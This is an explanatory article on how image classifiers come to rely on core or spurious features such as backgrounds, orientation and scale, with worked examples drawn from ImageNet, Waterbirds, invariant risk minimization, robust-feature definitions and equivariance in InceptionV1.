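# Robust and Spurious Features in Image Classifiers: Orientation, Scale and Background

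## How an image classifier learns from labelled photographs

An image classifier is a computer program that takes in a photograph and returns one name from a fixed list, such as "dumbbell" or "golden retriever". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which consist of many layers of simple arithmetic controlled by a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Engineers start with arbitrary values and use an algorithm to adjust them gradually on photographs that people have already labelled, until the network's answers mostly agree with the labels.

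*Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), a post on Google's research blog, gives the example of training a network on many pictures of forks. The hope is that the network will learn what makes something a fork, a handle and two to four tines, and that its answer will not depend on the fork's shape, size, colour or orientation. ("Shape" presumably means the overall outline, since having tines is also a matter of shape.) The post then describes a failure, in which a network's synthesised pictures of dumbbells came with arms attached.

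For each training photograph of a fork, the network receives a grid of pixels and the word "fork". Nothing outlines the fork or indicates that the napkin next to it is irrelevant. In *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) similarly observe that a classifier meant to separate water birds from land birds is trained on images and labels, with no explicit information about what defines either type of bird.

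### From pixels to class scores

A colour photograph reaches the network as a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel for red, green and blue. The numbers then pass through a stack of layers, typically 10 to 30 in the networks that Mordvintsev and his co-authors described. Each layer contains many small units called neurons. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined a network called InceptionV1 neuron by neuron. Each neuron in that network computes a weighted sum of outputs from the layer before and replaces a negative result with zero. These weights make up most of the network's parameters.

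With suitable weights, a neuron's output rises when the image has a particular property and stays low otherwise. A feature is a property that a network computes and uses in this way. Olah and colleagues found edge and curve detectors in the early layers of InceptionV1 and detectors for floppy ears and wheels in the later ones. The network builds later features from earlier ones, such as a dog's head from eyes, snout, fur and tongue. Neurons and features do not match one to one. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and they treat a feature more generally as a pattern of activity across several neurons. They acknowledge that researchers disagree about how much of what networks do can be explained by such readable features.

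The last layer produces one number for each class on the list, the class score (or logit). A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. If s_k is the score of class k, its probability is

p_k = exp(s_k) / (exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) + … + exp(s_K)),

where K is the number of classes. Suppose that a network with three classes gives a photograph the scores 2 for fork, 1 for spoon and 0 for knife. The probabilities come out at about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Because all classes share the same denominator, as the textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) points out, raising one probability automatically lowers the others.

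Most networks in this field use one of two designs. The first, the convolutional network, applies the same small grid of weights, 5 by 5 for instance, at every position in the image, so a detector that responds to a tine in the left half also responds to the same tine in the right half. Each layer combines information from a small neighbourhood, so only neurons many layers deep depend on most of the image.

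The other design is the vision transformer, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. It cuts the image into square patches (an image of 224 by 224 pixels yields 196 patches of 16 by 16) and turns each patch into a list of numbers, with an added code for its position. It then puts an extra list, the classification token, at the front. In every layer, an operation called self-attention updates each list with a weighted mixture of all the lists, and the network computes its class scores from the final state of the classification token. This design builds in far fewer assumptions about images than a convolutional network does. The paper reports that the transformer has to learn the spatial relations between patches from scratch, and that it scored a few percentage points below comparable convolutional networks when trained only on ImageNet's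 1.3 million photographs. The gap disappeared with 14 million to 300 million training images. Neither design, in its standard form, has a component that separates an object from its surroundings.

### What the loss rewards

Training uses a loss, which measures how wrong the network's answer is. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss, which for a single photograph is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the labelled class. In the cutlery example, if the label is "fork", the loss is −ln(0.67), or about 0.40. If the network had given "fork" a probability of 0.9, the loss would be about 0.11, and with a probability of 1 it would be zero.

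Gradient descent then changes the parameters so as to reduce the loss. The training program computes the gradient, which gives, for every parameter, the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. It then moves all the parameters a small step the other way:

new parameters = old parameters − η × gradient,

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. In practice the program averages the gradient over a small batch of photographs and repeats the step a great many times.

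The gradient for each class score is the predicted probability of that class, minus one if it is the labelled class. For the example above this gives about −0.33 for fork, +0.24 for spoon and +0.09 for knife, so the step raises the fork score and lowers the other two. The program carries this correction back through the layers to every weight that contributed to the scores. If a neuron that responds to tines was active, its connection to the fork score grows stronger. The same happens to a neuron that responds to white tablecloths if there was one in the picture.

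The tablecloth connection will weaken again over many photographs if tablecloths appear just as often with other labels. If they appear mainly with forks, minimizing the loss does not require removing the connection. A photograph affects the loss only through its class scores, so two networks that produce identical scores on every training photograph have the same loss, even if they compute those scores from different features.

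Engineers can also guide what the classifier learns through data augmentation. They train it on altered copies of the photographs, such as crops, flips and rescalings, and keep the labels the same.

### ImageNet and its single label

Much of the evidence about classifiers comes from networks trained on the ImageNet challenge dataset. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the dataset was built. The version in use since 2012 has 1,000 classes and 1,281,167 training photographs, with 732 to 1,300 per class, plus 50,000 validation and 100,000 test photographs. The classes include dumbbells and forklifts but not forks, so the fork is only an illustration.

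To collect labelled pictures, the organisers searched Flickr and other image search engines for the names of each class, including translations. They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to say whether each picture contained the object, and kept the pictures for which a convincing majority said yes. They encouraged workers to accept pictures even if the scene was cluttered or the object was partly hidden. Each picture got one label, which records the answer to a yes-or-no question about the whole picture. In the average class, one instance of the labelled object covers 35.8% of the image area and there are 1.61 instances per picture, so much of the image the network receives shows something else.

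Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, rechecked the validation photographs with trained annotators. They found that 33.3% of the pictures show objects from more than one of the 1,000 classes, and 3.8% show no object from any class. One picture labelled "computer mouse" also contains a keyboard, a desk, a mobile phone, a T-shirt, a sweatshirt and a window shade, most of which have their own classes. When a picture shows several objects, the label typically depends on the search query that found the picture, and often it does not name the most prominent object.

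Volkov and colleagues also judge about 12% of the original labels to be wrong. This is hard to reconcile with the 5 errors that Russakovsky and colleagues found in 1,500 test photographs. The gap is probably due in part to the two teams examining different pictures, and to the later team also revising class definitions and correcting fine distinctions between species. An earlier relabelling, *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), had already found deficiencies in the validation labels.

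The organisers of the challenge knew that a network might name an object from its setting. In 2011 they added a task in which the program also had to draw a box around the object, to test whether it had learned "the appearance of the target object itself rather than its image context". But according to Volkov and colleagues, researchers still most often report top-1 accuracy, which ignores location and measures only the share of photographs for which the labelled class gets the highest score.

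### Why ordinary test accuracy hides incidental cues

Accuracy on the training photographs proves little, because a large network can memorise them. Researchers therefore measure accuracy on a separate test set that is not used in training. The standard method is to split one pool of photographs at random, so that the training and test sets follow the same distribution, meaning that each kind of picture is about as common in one set as in the other. ImageNet comes close to this because its organisers gathered the validation and test photographs with the same search-and-verify method as the training photographs.

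Testing a classifier on randomly held-out photographs detects memorisation but not reliance on an incidental cue, because a random split preserves the cue. If nine in ten forks in the full set of photographs lie on a dining table, about nine in ten forks in the test set do too, so a rule that relies on the table works as well on the test photographs as on the training ones.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* with a simple dataset of stars and moons. In the training images, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: classifying by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) or by location. A plain three-layer network did very well on new images with the same arrangement. When the researchers broke the link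 between object and location, its performance fell to random guessing, so it had learned the location rule. They call a rule a shortcut if it works on data like the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. They add that the design of a convolutional network prevents it from learning this particular shortcut. Convolution does not prevent a network from counting white pixels, however.

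The same thing happens with real data. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's rate of pneumonia. A test set from the original hospitals would not have revealed the problem, because it would have contained the same tokens and rates.

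In an example with invented numbers, a classifier has to tell forks from screwdrivers, and the test set holds 1,000 photographs in the same proportions as the training set. One possible rule uses only the background, labelling a photograph "fork" if it shows a dining table and "screwdriver" if it shows a workbench. Another uses only the presence of tines and is right nine times in ten, whatever the background.

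| Invented figures | On a dining table | On a workbench |
|---|---|---|
| **Fork** | 450 photographs: background rule 450 right, tine rule 405 right | 50 photographs: background rule 0 right, tine rule 45 right |
| **Screwdriver** | 50 photographs: background rule 0 right, tine rule 45 right | 450 photographs: background rule 450 right, tine rule 405 right |

Both rules get 900 photographs right, an accuracy of 90%, and no comparison of overall test scores will tell them apart.

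The two rules score differently as soon as the proportions change. If a hardware shop photographs its stock so that each of the four combinations makes up 250 of 1,000 pictures, the tine rule still scores 90%, but the background rule drops to 50%. A difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is later used on is called a distribution shift. In the shop's case, only the mix of pictures has changed, and the correct label for any given picture stays the same. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) calls this kind of shift covariate shift.

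However, a fall in accuracy on new data does not by itself prove that a classifier has learned a shortcut. Networks trained on ImageNet did unexpectedly worse on ImageNetV2, a later test set whose makers closely followed the original collection process. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) traces an important part of that fall to a difference in the proportion of photographs that deserve more than one label. Researchers can attribute a fall to the background only if they know which background each photograph has.

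Worst-group accuracy uses that knowledge. The evaluator sorts the test photographs into groups, one for each combination of class and incidental cue, computes the accuracy in each group and reports the lowest. In the invented example, worst-group accuracy is 90% for the tine rule and 0% for the background rule.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, applied the measure to Waterbirds, a dataset they made by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water. Most water birds appear over water and most land birds over land; only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a water bird on land. A standard convolutional network trained in the ordinary way reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images from the same distribution, but only 60.0% in its worst group. It classified the training images correctly in every group, including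 the rare ones, so training accuracy would not have revealed the weakness either.

To use the measure, someone must decide in advance which cue to check and record it for every test photograph. A classifier can therefore score well across backgrounds while depending on a cue that nobody listed. The smallest group may also hold so few pictures that its measured accuracy is only a rough estimate.

The fork example therefore raises two questions that need separate tests. The first is which changes the classifier tolerates, such as whether its answer stays the same when the fork is upside down or half the size. The second is whether it uses the tines or the table as evidence. Success on one test does not imply success on the other. A rule based only on the background would pass every test that rotated the fork but left the table unchanged, because it does not depend on the fork. A rule based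 only on the tines might still fail when they point in an unfamiliar direction.

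## What makes a feature core, spurious or robust

Relying on a dining table to identify a fork seems clearly wrong, but researchers give different reasons why. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) reviews 287 papers on "spurious" correlations and records what each one treated as the problem. In 44% of the papers, the problem was that the correlation does not carry over to new data, in 36% that it is irrelevant to the task, in 28% that relying on it does harm, and in 18% that a person would not rely on it. A paper could fall into more than one category. Only 4% used the definition from statistics, under which a correlation is spurious if it is not causal.

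All of these definitions give the same answer for the metal token on the X-ray scans but different answers for cases such as the water around a snorkel, so it matters which one a study uses.

### Parts of the object

The most direct way to decide whether a feature is core or spurious is to ask people. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) call a visual feature core for a class if it is always part of the object's definition, and spurious if it tends to appear with the object but is not part of it. Their spurious features include fingers for the class "band aid", food for "plate" and flowers for "butterfly". Paid workers decided whether each feature belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background, and judged 160 of 1,160 features spurious.

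This definition requires no knowledge of future data and no theory of causes, but it depends heavily on wording. In their first trials, Singla and Feizi described a spurious feature as one that could be removed without changing the label. Workers then marked a dog's limbs as spurious, because a dog without visible limbs is still recognisably a dog. Most objects have several parts that are each enough to identify them, so a removal test can lead workers to mark every part as spurious. The researchers switched to asking whether the feature was part of the relevant object definition, which made limbs core.

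Later work has not settled what counts as part of an object. *SpurLens* (2025), which looks for spurious cues in models that handle both images and text, uses a written prompt to filter out parts of the object. Under this prompt, something is a part only if the object generally cannot exist without it. In the prompt's examples, a collar is not part of a dog but soil is part of a plant pot, even though a plant pot can be empty. *DASH* (2025), which studies models that report objects that are not in the picture, also excludes parts. It adds that a spurious feature often appears with the object and may lead a model to recognise the object when it is absent.

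The class list also affects what counts as the object. Bell and Wang discuss an ImageNet photograph of an angler posing with a tench, a kind of fish. ImageNet has a class for the tench but none for anglers or people, so everything except the fish is treated as irrelevant, though the photographer may well have seen it differently. Steinmann and colleagues similarly point out that if the task were to sort birds by habitat, the background would be relevant and the plumage spurious.

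Singla and Feizi also give a more formal version. If L is the label, C the core features and S the spurious ones, then L and S are independent once C is known:

P(L | C, S) = P(L | C).

Someone who can see the tines clearly learns nothing more about the label from the table. But the equation assumes that C is fully visible. If the fork is blurred or half hidden, the table does carry extra information, even though it is still not part of the fork. Singla and Feizi acknowledge that their formal definition is incomplete, because there may be other confounding factors.

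### Associations that vary between environments

In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) define spurious correlations by looking at the data instead of the object. They call a correlation spurious if there is no reason to expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. They imagine photographs of cows from two countries, where 80% of the cows stand on green pasture in one country and 90% in the other. The link between cows and grass is strong in both countries, but its strength varies, and they take this variation as the sign that a classifier should ignore the link.

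They call each source of data an environment. A representation Φ turns an image into features, and a classifier w turns the features into an answer. Φ "elicits an invariant predictor" if one and the same w is the best possible classifier in every environment. For the cross-entropy loss, this amounts to requiring that

E[Y | Φ(X) = h] is the same in every environment,

for every feature value h that the environments share. A given reading of the features has to mean the same thing everywhere.

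Their experiment with coloured digits illustrates the idea. They labelled handwritten digits 0 to 4 as 0 and digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so the digit's shape predicted the label only 75% of the time. They also coloured each digit red or green. The colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test environment.

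Ordinary training on the pooled data produced a network that was right 87.4% of the time in training and 17.1% in the test. Arjovsky and colleagues then trained a network to minimise

Σ over environments e of [ R_e(Φ) + λ · ‖gradient of R_e(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1‖² ],

where R_e is the average loss in environment e, w is a dummy number that multiplies the network's scores, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. A network that relied on colour and was 85% confident would be too cautious in one environment and too confident in the other. Scaling its scores up or down would therefore reduce the loss in each environment, and the penalty would be positive. Shape is right 75% of the time in both, so a network that relied on shape with the appropriate confidence would incur no penalty. The new network scored 70.8% in training and 66.9% in the test, fairly close to the 73.0% that a network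 scored in the test when it saw the digits only in grey.

The definition works only if the spurious association varies between the training environments. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which applies the method to text, states this assumption and uses training sets built to differ in the strength of the correlation. If arms accompanied 90% of dumbbells in every environment, "arm present" would count as invariant. Randomly shuffling photographs from different sources has a similar effect because, as Arjovsky and colleagues point out, it destroys the information about which associations are stable.

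*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) proves that in some settings invariant risk minimization misses the truly invariant predictor, even with infinitely many training environments, and does worse on new environments than ordinary training. This result is evidence against this method of finding stable features, but not against stability as a criterion.

A harder problem for the criterion is deciding which environments to include. Bell and Wang observe that no correlation holds under every possible distribution, because each one fails in some of them. Even tines are a less reliable sign of a fork in a drawer full of sporks. A claim that a correlation is stable therefore has to specify the range of conditions over which it is supposed to hold.

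### Causes of the label

Statisticians usually call a correlation spurious if neither variable causes the other, so that it arises by chance or from a common cause. On a popular account of causation, X causes Y if changing X would change Y. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and the brightness of the night, which are correlated because both depend on the phase of the moon. Changing the tide would not brighten the sky, so the correlation is spurious in the statistical sense. But it is stable, and someone could use the brightness of the night to predict the tides reasonably well, so a feature can generalise without being causal.

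In photographs, the direction of causation between pixels and label is not obvious. Arjovsky and colleagues end their paper with an imaginary conversation about this between two students. One reports the view that recognising handwritten digits is "anticausal", because the writer had a digit in mind and this produced the pixels. If so, a fork likewise causes the pixels that show its tines. Those pixels do not cause the label any more than the table does, so a strict causal definition would make both spurious. The other student replies that the pixels do cause the label, because a person looked at them to choose it.

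The reply suggests a workable test, to edit the photograph and ask whether a person would now label it differently. Replacing the tines with the bowl of a spoon would change the label, but replacing the table with a workbench would not. The test is less clear-cut for ImageNet, because the labels came partly from search queries and may also have been influenced by the words around a picture on a website.

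### Shortcuts, confounders and Clever Hans

The term "shortcut", from the star-and-moon experiment, describes a decision rule, not a feature. Geirhos and colleagues place shortcuts within nested sets of decision rules. Only some rules solve the training images, and only some of those also solve new images from the same distribution. Shortcuts solve both, but only the intended solution keeps working when the distribution changes in ways the designer cares about. They accept that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", although they think people often have clear expectations about it.

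A shortcut can rely on an attribute of the object itself, not just the background. Counting white pixels to tell stars from moons relies on the object's size, and would fail if the sizes varied. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a picture of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, which standard networks classify as an elephant. Elephants do have that texture, but it is a mistake to classify by texture alone and ignore the shape.

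Steinmann and colleagues propose definitions for the overlapping terms. They call a correlation spurious if it links the label to a feature irrelevant to the intended task, and they say a shortcut occurs when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. Using a shortcut is also called "Clever Hans behaviour", after a horse that seemed to understand questions but was reading the questioner's face. They would reserve "confounder" for a common cause, such as a bird's characteristics, which influence both where it lives and whether people call it a water bird. Many machine-learning papers instead use "confounder" for the spurious feature itself.

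They also separate spurious correlations by origin. Water birds spend more time near water than other birds do, so the correlation between water birds and water backgrounds is "world-induced". If a photographer's signature happened to appear only on the photographs of water birds, the correlation between signature and label would be "sampling-induced". Better sampling could remove the correlation with the signature, but even a perfectly representative collection of bird photographs would contain the correlation with water.

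Steinmann and colleagues' definition conflicts with an earlier one. In *The Clever Hans Mirage*, Ye and colleagues (2024) define a spurious attribute as one that does not predict the label, and assume that the same attribute occurs with more than one class. Steinmann and colleagues object that a spurious correlation can be perfect. If every water bird in a dataset were over water and every land bird over land, the background would always predict the label, even though "water bird" does not mean a bird over water. This objection seems right. The perfect case is also the most dangerous, because a network could then rely on the background and still classify every training photograph correctly.

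A feature is core if it belongs to the labelled object itself, and spurious if it predicts the label in the training data without being part of what the label means. A contextual cue is anything outside the object that carries information about its class. Most contextual cues are spurious, but the colour of Arjovsky and colleagues' digits was spurious without being contextual. For ImageNet's "lakeside" class, the surroundings are part of what the label means, so they are not spurious.

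### Robust to which changes?

"Robust" has a precise definition in research on adversarial examples, which are images that someone has altered so slightly that a person notices nothing, but a network changes its answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, consider two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f assigns a number to each image x, scaled so that its mean is 0 and its variance is 1. The feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above 0, if

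E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ,

where E is the average over all images and their labels. In other words, f tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above 0, if

E[min over allowed changes δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ.

To be robust in this sense, a feature must remain useful on average even when an adversary alters each image in whatever allowed way damages the feature most. In the experiments, the allowed changes are small adjustments to pixel values, with a fixed limit on their total size.

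Ordinary training selects features only for usefulness, so a network will learn useful features whether or not they are robust. To demonstrate this, Ilyas and colleagues chose a random new class for each training image, altered the pixels slightly until a standard network predicted that class, and relabelled the image to match. To a person, the resulting dataset looks mislabelled throughout. A new network trained on it still did well on ordinary, correctly labelled test images, so the faint patterns added to the pixels must carry real information about the classes.

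This does not explain every adversarial example. Some are what *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one network rather than predictive patterns in the data. Ilyas and colleagues had already allowed for that possibility. They also warn that their formal definition may not match the intuitive idea exactly, since a robust feature combined with a useless one could technically count as useful but non-robust.

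The set of allowed changes is the useful part of the definition for backgrounds, because the formula doesn't require the changes to be small. They can also be rotations, changes of size or the removal of a person from the picture, and the same feature can be robust to one set of changes but not to another.

For example, suppose half the photographs in a collection show dumbbells. An arm appears in 90% of the dumbbell photographs and 10% of the others, and a detector for dumbbell-like shapes responds to 80% of the dumbbell photographs and 20% of the others. Each feature is +1 when present and −1 when absent. For the arm, y · f(x) averages 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 in both classes, so its usefulness is 0.8. The shape's usefulness is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The table gives the same quantity after the worst allowed change to each photograph, assuming the arm detector works at any angle and size.

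| Allowed changes | Arm present | Dumbbell shape, detected at any angle and size | Dumbbell shape, detected only when upright |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Rotating or rescaling the whole picture | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.2 or lower |
| Removing the person | −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

An adversary who is allowed to remove people can remove the arm from every dumbbell photograph, which lowers the average for those photographs to −1. Removing people from the other photographs would only make the feature more accurate, so the adversary leaves them unchanged and their average stays at 0.8. The overall average is the mean of the two, −0.1.

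This is why a classifier can tolerate changes in orientation and size and still rely on context. Turning a photograph upside down also turns the arm, but does not remove it. The last column shows the opposite case, a core feature that still works when the person is removed but not when the image is rotated.

Calling a feature "robust" means very little without naming the changes it is robust to. For example, robustness to small pixel changes does not guarantee robustness to new backgrounds. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, cite earlier work in which training against such pixel changes made networks rely more on spurious features.

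### The lone dumbbell

The same numbers show how a network could reject a dumbbell that lies on the floor by itself. Suppose that the two clues are independent within each class, meaning that arms are as common among dumbbells with a clearly visible shape as among the rest. The evidence then multiplies:

final odds = prior odds × evidence from shape × evidence from arm.

The classes are equally common, so the prior odds are 1:1. A dumbbell-like shape is four times as common among dumbbells as among other objects (80% against 20%), and an arm is nine times as common (90% against 10%). When both are present, these factors multiply to give odds of 36:1 for a dumbbell, or a probability of about 97%. When the shape is present but the arm is missing, the arm's factor is 1/9 (10% against 90%). The odds are then 4:9, or a probability of about 31%, so the network classifies the image as "not a dumbbell".

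In a collection of 1,000 dumbbell photographs and 1,000 others, the photographs with a dumbbell-like shape would divide as follows.

| Dumbbell-like shape, and | Dumbbells | Other objects | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| an arm | 720 | 20 | 36:1 |
| no arm | 80 | 180 | 4:9 |

Rejecting every armless shape would misclassify 80 dumbbells, whereas accepting them all would misclassify 180 other objects. To minimize errors on such photographs, a network with only these two clues would have to reject the lone dumbbell. Training pushes it in that direction because the average cross-entropy loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the real proportions. The difference between the two class scores equals the natural logarithm of the odds. The shape adds about 1.4 to this difference, and the arm adds or subtracts about 2.2, so the arm determines the prediction whenever the clues disagree.

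Now suppose that a shop uses the classifier on photographs of its stock, taken with and without human models, and that arms appear equally often with every kind of object. The arm no longer carries any information, so its factor should be 1:1, and the correct odds for a dumbbell-like shape are 4:1 with or without an arm. The network still applies the old factor of 1:9 when there is no arm, so it still rejects dumbbells photographed alone. Because it follows the arm whenever the two clues conflict, its accuracy falls from 90% to 50%, while a rule based on shape alone would be 80% accurate on both the original photographs and the shop's.

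If arms appear in a share q of dumbbell photographs and 1 − q of the others, the rule that predicts from the arm is right with probability q. It is more accurate than the shape rule as long as q is above 80%. The correlation with arms can therefore weaken somewhat before the network would do better to rely on shape.

### Is using context an error?

Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, criticize the habit of dismissing every correlation between an object and its background as spurious. They cite a long line of object detection research, by Antonio Torralba and others, in which the surroundings help identify an object, sometimes more than the object itself does. They also cite studies in which people use context to interpret cluttered or ambiguous scenes. In one of their examples, a bear's facial markings are partly hidden, and its habitat helps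 identify the species.

They describe a supporting experiment in which other researchers trained one classifier on the part of each ImageNet picture inside the box around the object and another on the part outside it. The background classifier correctly identified nearly 75% of the pictures that the object classifier got wrong. The two parts must therefore carry partly different information, and a classifier that ignores the background loses some of it.

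Janouskova and colleagues compared the accuracy of existing models on whole photographs and on automatic crops around the object, and found that removing context helped in some cases and hurt in others. On ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, cropping raised the accuracy of the ConvNeXt network from 10.4% to 30.0%. On Hard ImageNet, whose classes have a strong link between object and background, it lowered the accuracy of SigLIP2, a model trained on images and text, from 74.4% to 57.3%. Neither result isolates the effect of context, because cropping also enlarges the object, and the researchers attribute the poor results on Hard ImageNet to crops that failed to locate the object properly.

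The usual reply is that context helps only while the correlation lasts. The dumbbell calculation bears this out. The arm was excellent evidence in the original collection and worthless in the shop, and the network could not have learned from the original photographs which situation it would meet. A core feature is linked to the label by the label's meaning, so that link is less likely to disappear when the pictures come from somewhere else. But some contextual correlations are stable too. Janouskova and colleagues mention that species of fungi have strong ties to particular environments. Using habitat would therefore make sense in a guide for mushroom pickers, provided that people photographed the mushrooms where they grew.

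The comparison with people partly supports both sides. According to Geirhos and colleagues, people react faster when an object appears in its expected setting, but missing context affects their answers much less than a network's. One possible explanation is that people get stronger evidence from shape. If a clear view of a dumbbell gave a person evidence of 1,000:1, the missing arm would reduce this only to about 111:1, and the answer would not change. On this reading, the imagined network's main weakness is its poor evidence from shape, which lets a moderately informative arm determine its answer.

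The same reasoning predicts that context should have a graded effect, since a rare combination of object and background is stronger evidence against the object than a slightly unusual one. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) reports that recognition declines steadily as the background becomes less related in meaning to the object, and notes that researchers often describe such effects as shortcut learning. But a sensible use of context could equally produce a graded decline, so the decline alone cannot show that the network is making an error. Calling it an error also requires deciding which combinations the network should handle.

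### Hard cases

Tolerance of rotation is not always desirable in a classifier. In many typefaces, a 6 turned upside down is a 9, so orientation is core for this pair, even though it is not a part of either digit the way tines are part of a fork. The editing test gives the same result, because a person who saw the 6 upside down would change the label. In the formula for robustness, a feature that separated the two digits perfectly would have a usefulness of 1, but its value would drop to −1 if the allowed changes included half-turns and the label stayed fixed. That set of changes would be wrong, because it should contain only changes that leave the correct label as it was, such as rotating a dumbbell.

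Water is not part of a snorkel, so it is spurious by the object-part definition. Whether its association with snorkels varies depends on which environments are compared. Water would be common in holiday photographs everywhere but rare in a shop's catalogue. Fatima and colleagues found that the association is strong in ImageNet. They removed the labelled objects from the validation photographs and filled the gaps with plausible background, yet a ConvNeXt network still often predicted the original label for some classes, including "snorkel". Predicting "snorkel" when none is present would be a serious fault in a shop's stock-taking program. For someone searching an album for pictures of people snorkelling, the water would be relevant evidence, and the same network might work quite well.

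Some objects are too small to identify on their own. Fatima and colleagues shrank objects until they filled one sixteenth of the picture and placed them in the centre of either their original background or a random one. ResNet-50, a standard network, recognised 38.6% of them on the original background and 8.7% on a random one. Random backgrounds can mislead the network, so the gap may not come only from the original background helping it. But if an object is too small to make out, its shape gives little evidence for one label over another (close to 1:1), and a classifier can either rely on the background or decline to answer. The people who label such photographs face the same difficulty. If they identified the object partly from its surroundings, changing the background might have changed their label, and the background would then count as core by the editing test.

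## How networks come to tolerate changes of orientation and size

Designers can build tolerance of rotation and rescaling into a network's architecture, or the network can learn it from photographs that show objects at many angles and sizes. Ordinary classifiers learn most of their tolerance from photographs, so they tolerate some changes much better than others.

### Invariance and equivariance

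Let f be a network or a part of one, x an image and g a transformation, such as a shift of ten pixels to the right. The transformed image is g·x. The function f is invariant to g if

f(g·x) = f(x),

so that the output stays the same. It is equivariant to g if

f(g·x) = g·f(x).

On the left-hand side, g acts on the image, and on the right-hand side it acts on the output in a corresponding way. Invariance is the special case in which g leaves the output unchanged.

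In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) give shifts in a convolutional network as the classic example of equivariance. Suppose a row of six pixels reads 0 0 1 0 0 0, and a detector for bright spots, applied at every position, gives the responses 0 0 1 0 0 0. If the spot moves two places to the right, the responses become 0 0 0 0 1 0. The detector is equivariant because its responses move with the picture. If the next step keeps only the largest response, the result is 1 in both cases. This output is invariant to the shift and no longer contains the spot's position.

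Real convolutional networks follow the formula only approximately. Many shrink the grid of responses by keeping every second value. If a striped pattern gives the responses 0 1 0 1 0 1, this step keeps 0 0 0, but after the pattern shifts by one pixel, it keeps 1 1 1. Engineers call this kind of error aliasing. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) found in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* that shrinking steps and non-linear steps, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, cause much of this error in convolutional networks.

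### Rotated and scaled detectors in InceptionV1

Convolution copies a detector to every position but not to other angles, so a network that needs rotated copies has to learn each one separately. InceptionV1, the network that Olah and colleagues examined neuron by neuron, did this for curves. One of its early layers has ten neurons that respond to curved lines with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. Their responses at one point in the image form a list:

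f(x) = (curve₁(x), curve₂(x), …, curve₁₀(x)).

If the ten orientations are evenly spaced, rotating the image 36 degrees around that point moves every response one place along the list. For example, (0.9, 0.2, 0, …, 0, 0.2) becomes (0.2, 0.9, 0.2, 0, …, 0). In the formula for equivariance, g rotates the image on the left and reorders the neurons on the right. Olah and colleagues say that the curve detectors satisfy the definition at least approximately.

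In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues tested whether the ten neurons detect the same thing by gradually rotating pictures that strongly excited one of them. As that neuron's response faded, the detector for the next orientation took over, and together the ten covered the full circle. The researchers also set all the weights of a curve-detecting circuit by hand, based on their understanding of how the original worked, and the result behaved much like the original. They do not rule out that the neurons occasionally respond to something other than a curve.

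The network builds each curve detector from simpler curve detectors in the previous layer. Positive weights, arranged along the path of the curve, connect it to simpler detectors with a similar orientation, and negative weights connect it to those with the opposite orientation. The next detector in the family has the same pattern of weights, rotated.

A circle detector combines the family of curve detectors into a unit that is invariant to rotation. It receives positive input from a curve detector of the appropriate orientation at each point around a ring. When the image turns, each piece of the circle moves to a new place on the ring, where a different curve detector responds to it, so the total input stays about the same.

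InceptionV1 handles size in a similar way, but usually spreads the copies of a detector over several layers. Small curve detectors feed a small circle detector in an early layer, and larger curve detectors feed a larger circle detector in a later one, with the same general pattern of weights. This makes sense because neurons in later layers depend on a larger area of the image. A wheel excites different circle detectors depending on how close the camera was. Later neurons have to respond to several of these detectors if the network's answer is not to depend on the distance.

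In the middle layers, Olah and colleagues found fewer rotated families but many mirror-image pairs of detectors. In the best-known example, InceptionV1 maintains separate pathways over three layers for dogs' heads facing left and right. Each pathway inhibits the other, which sharpens the distinction between them. The network then joins them in neurons that respond to a head facing either way.

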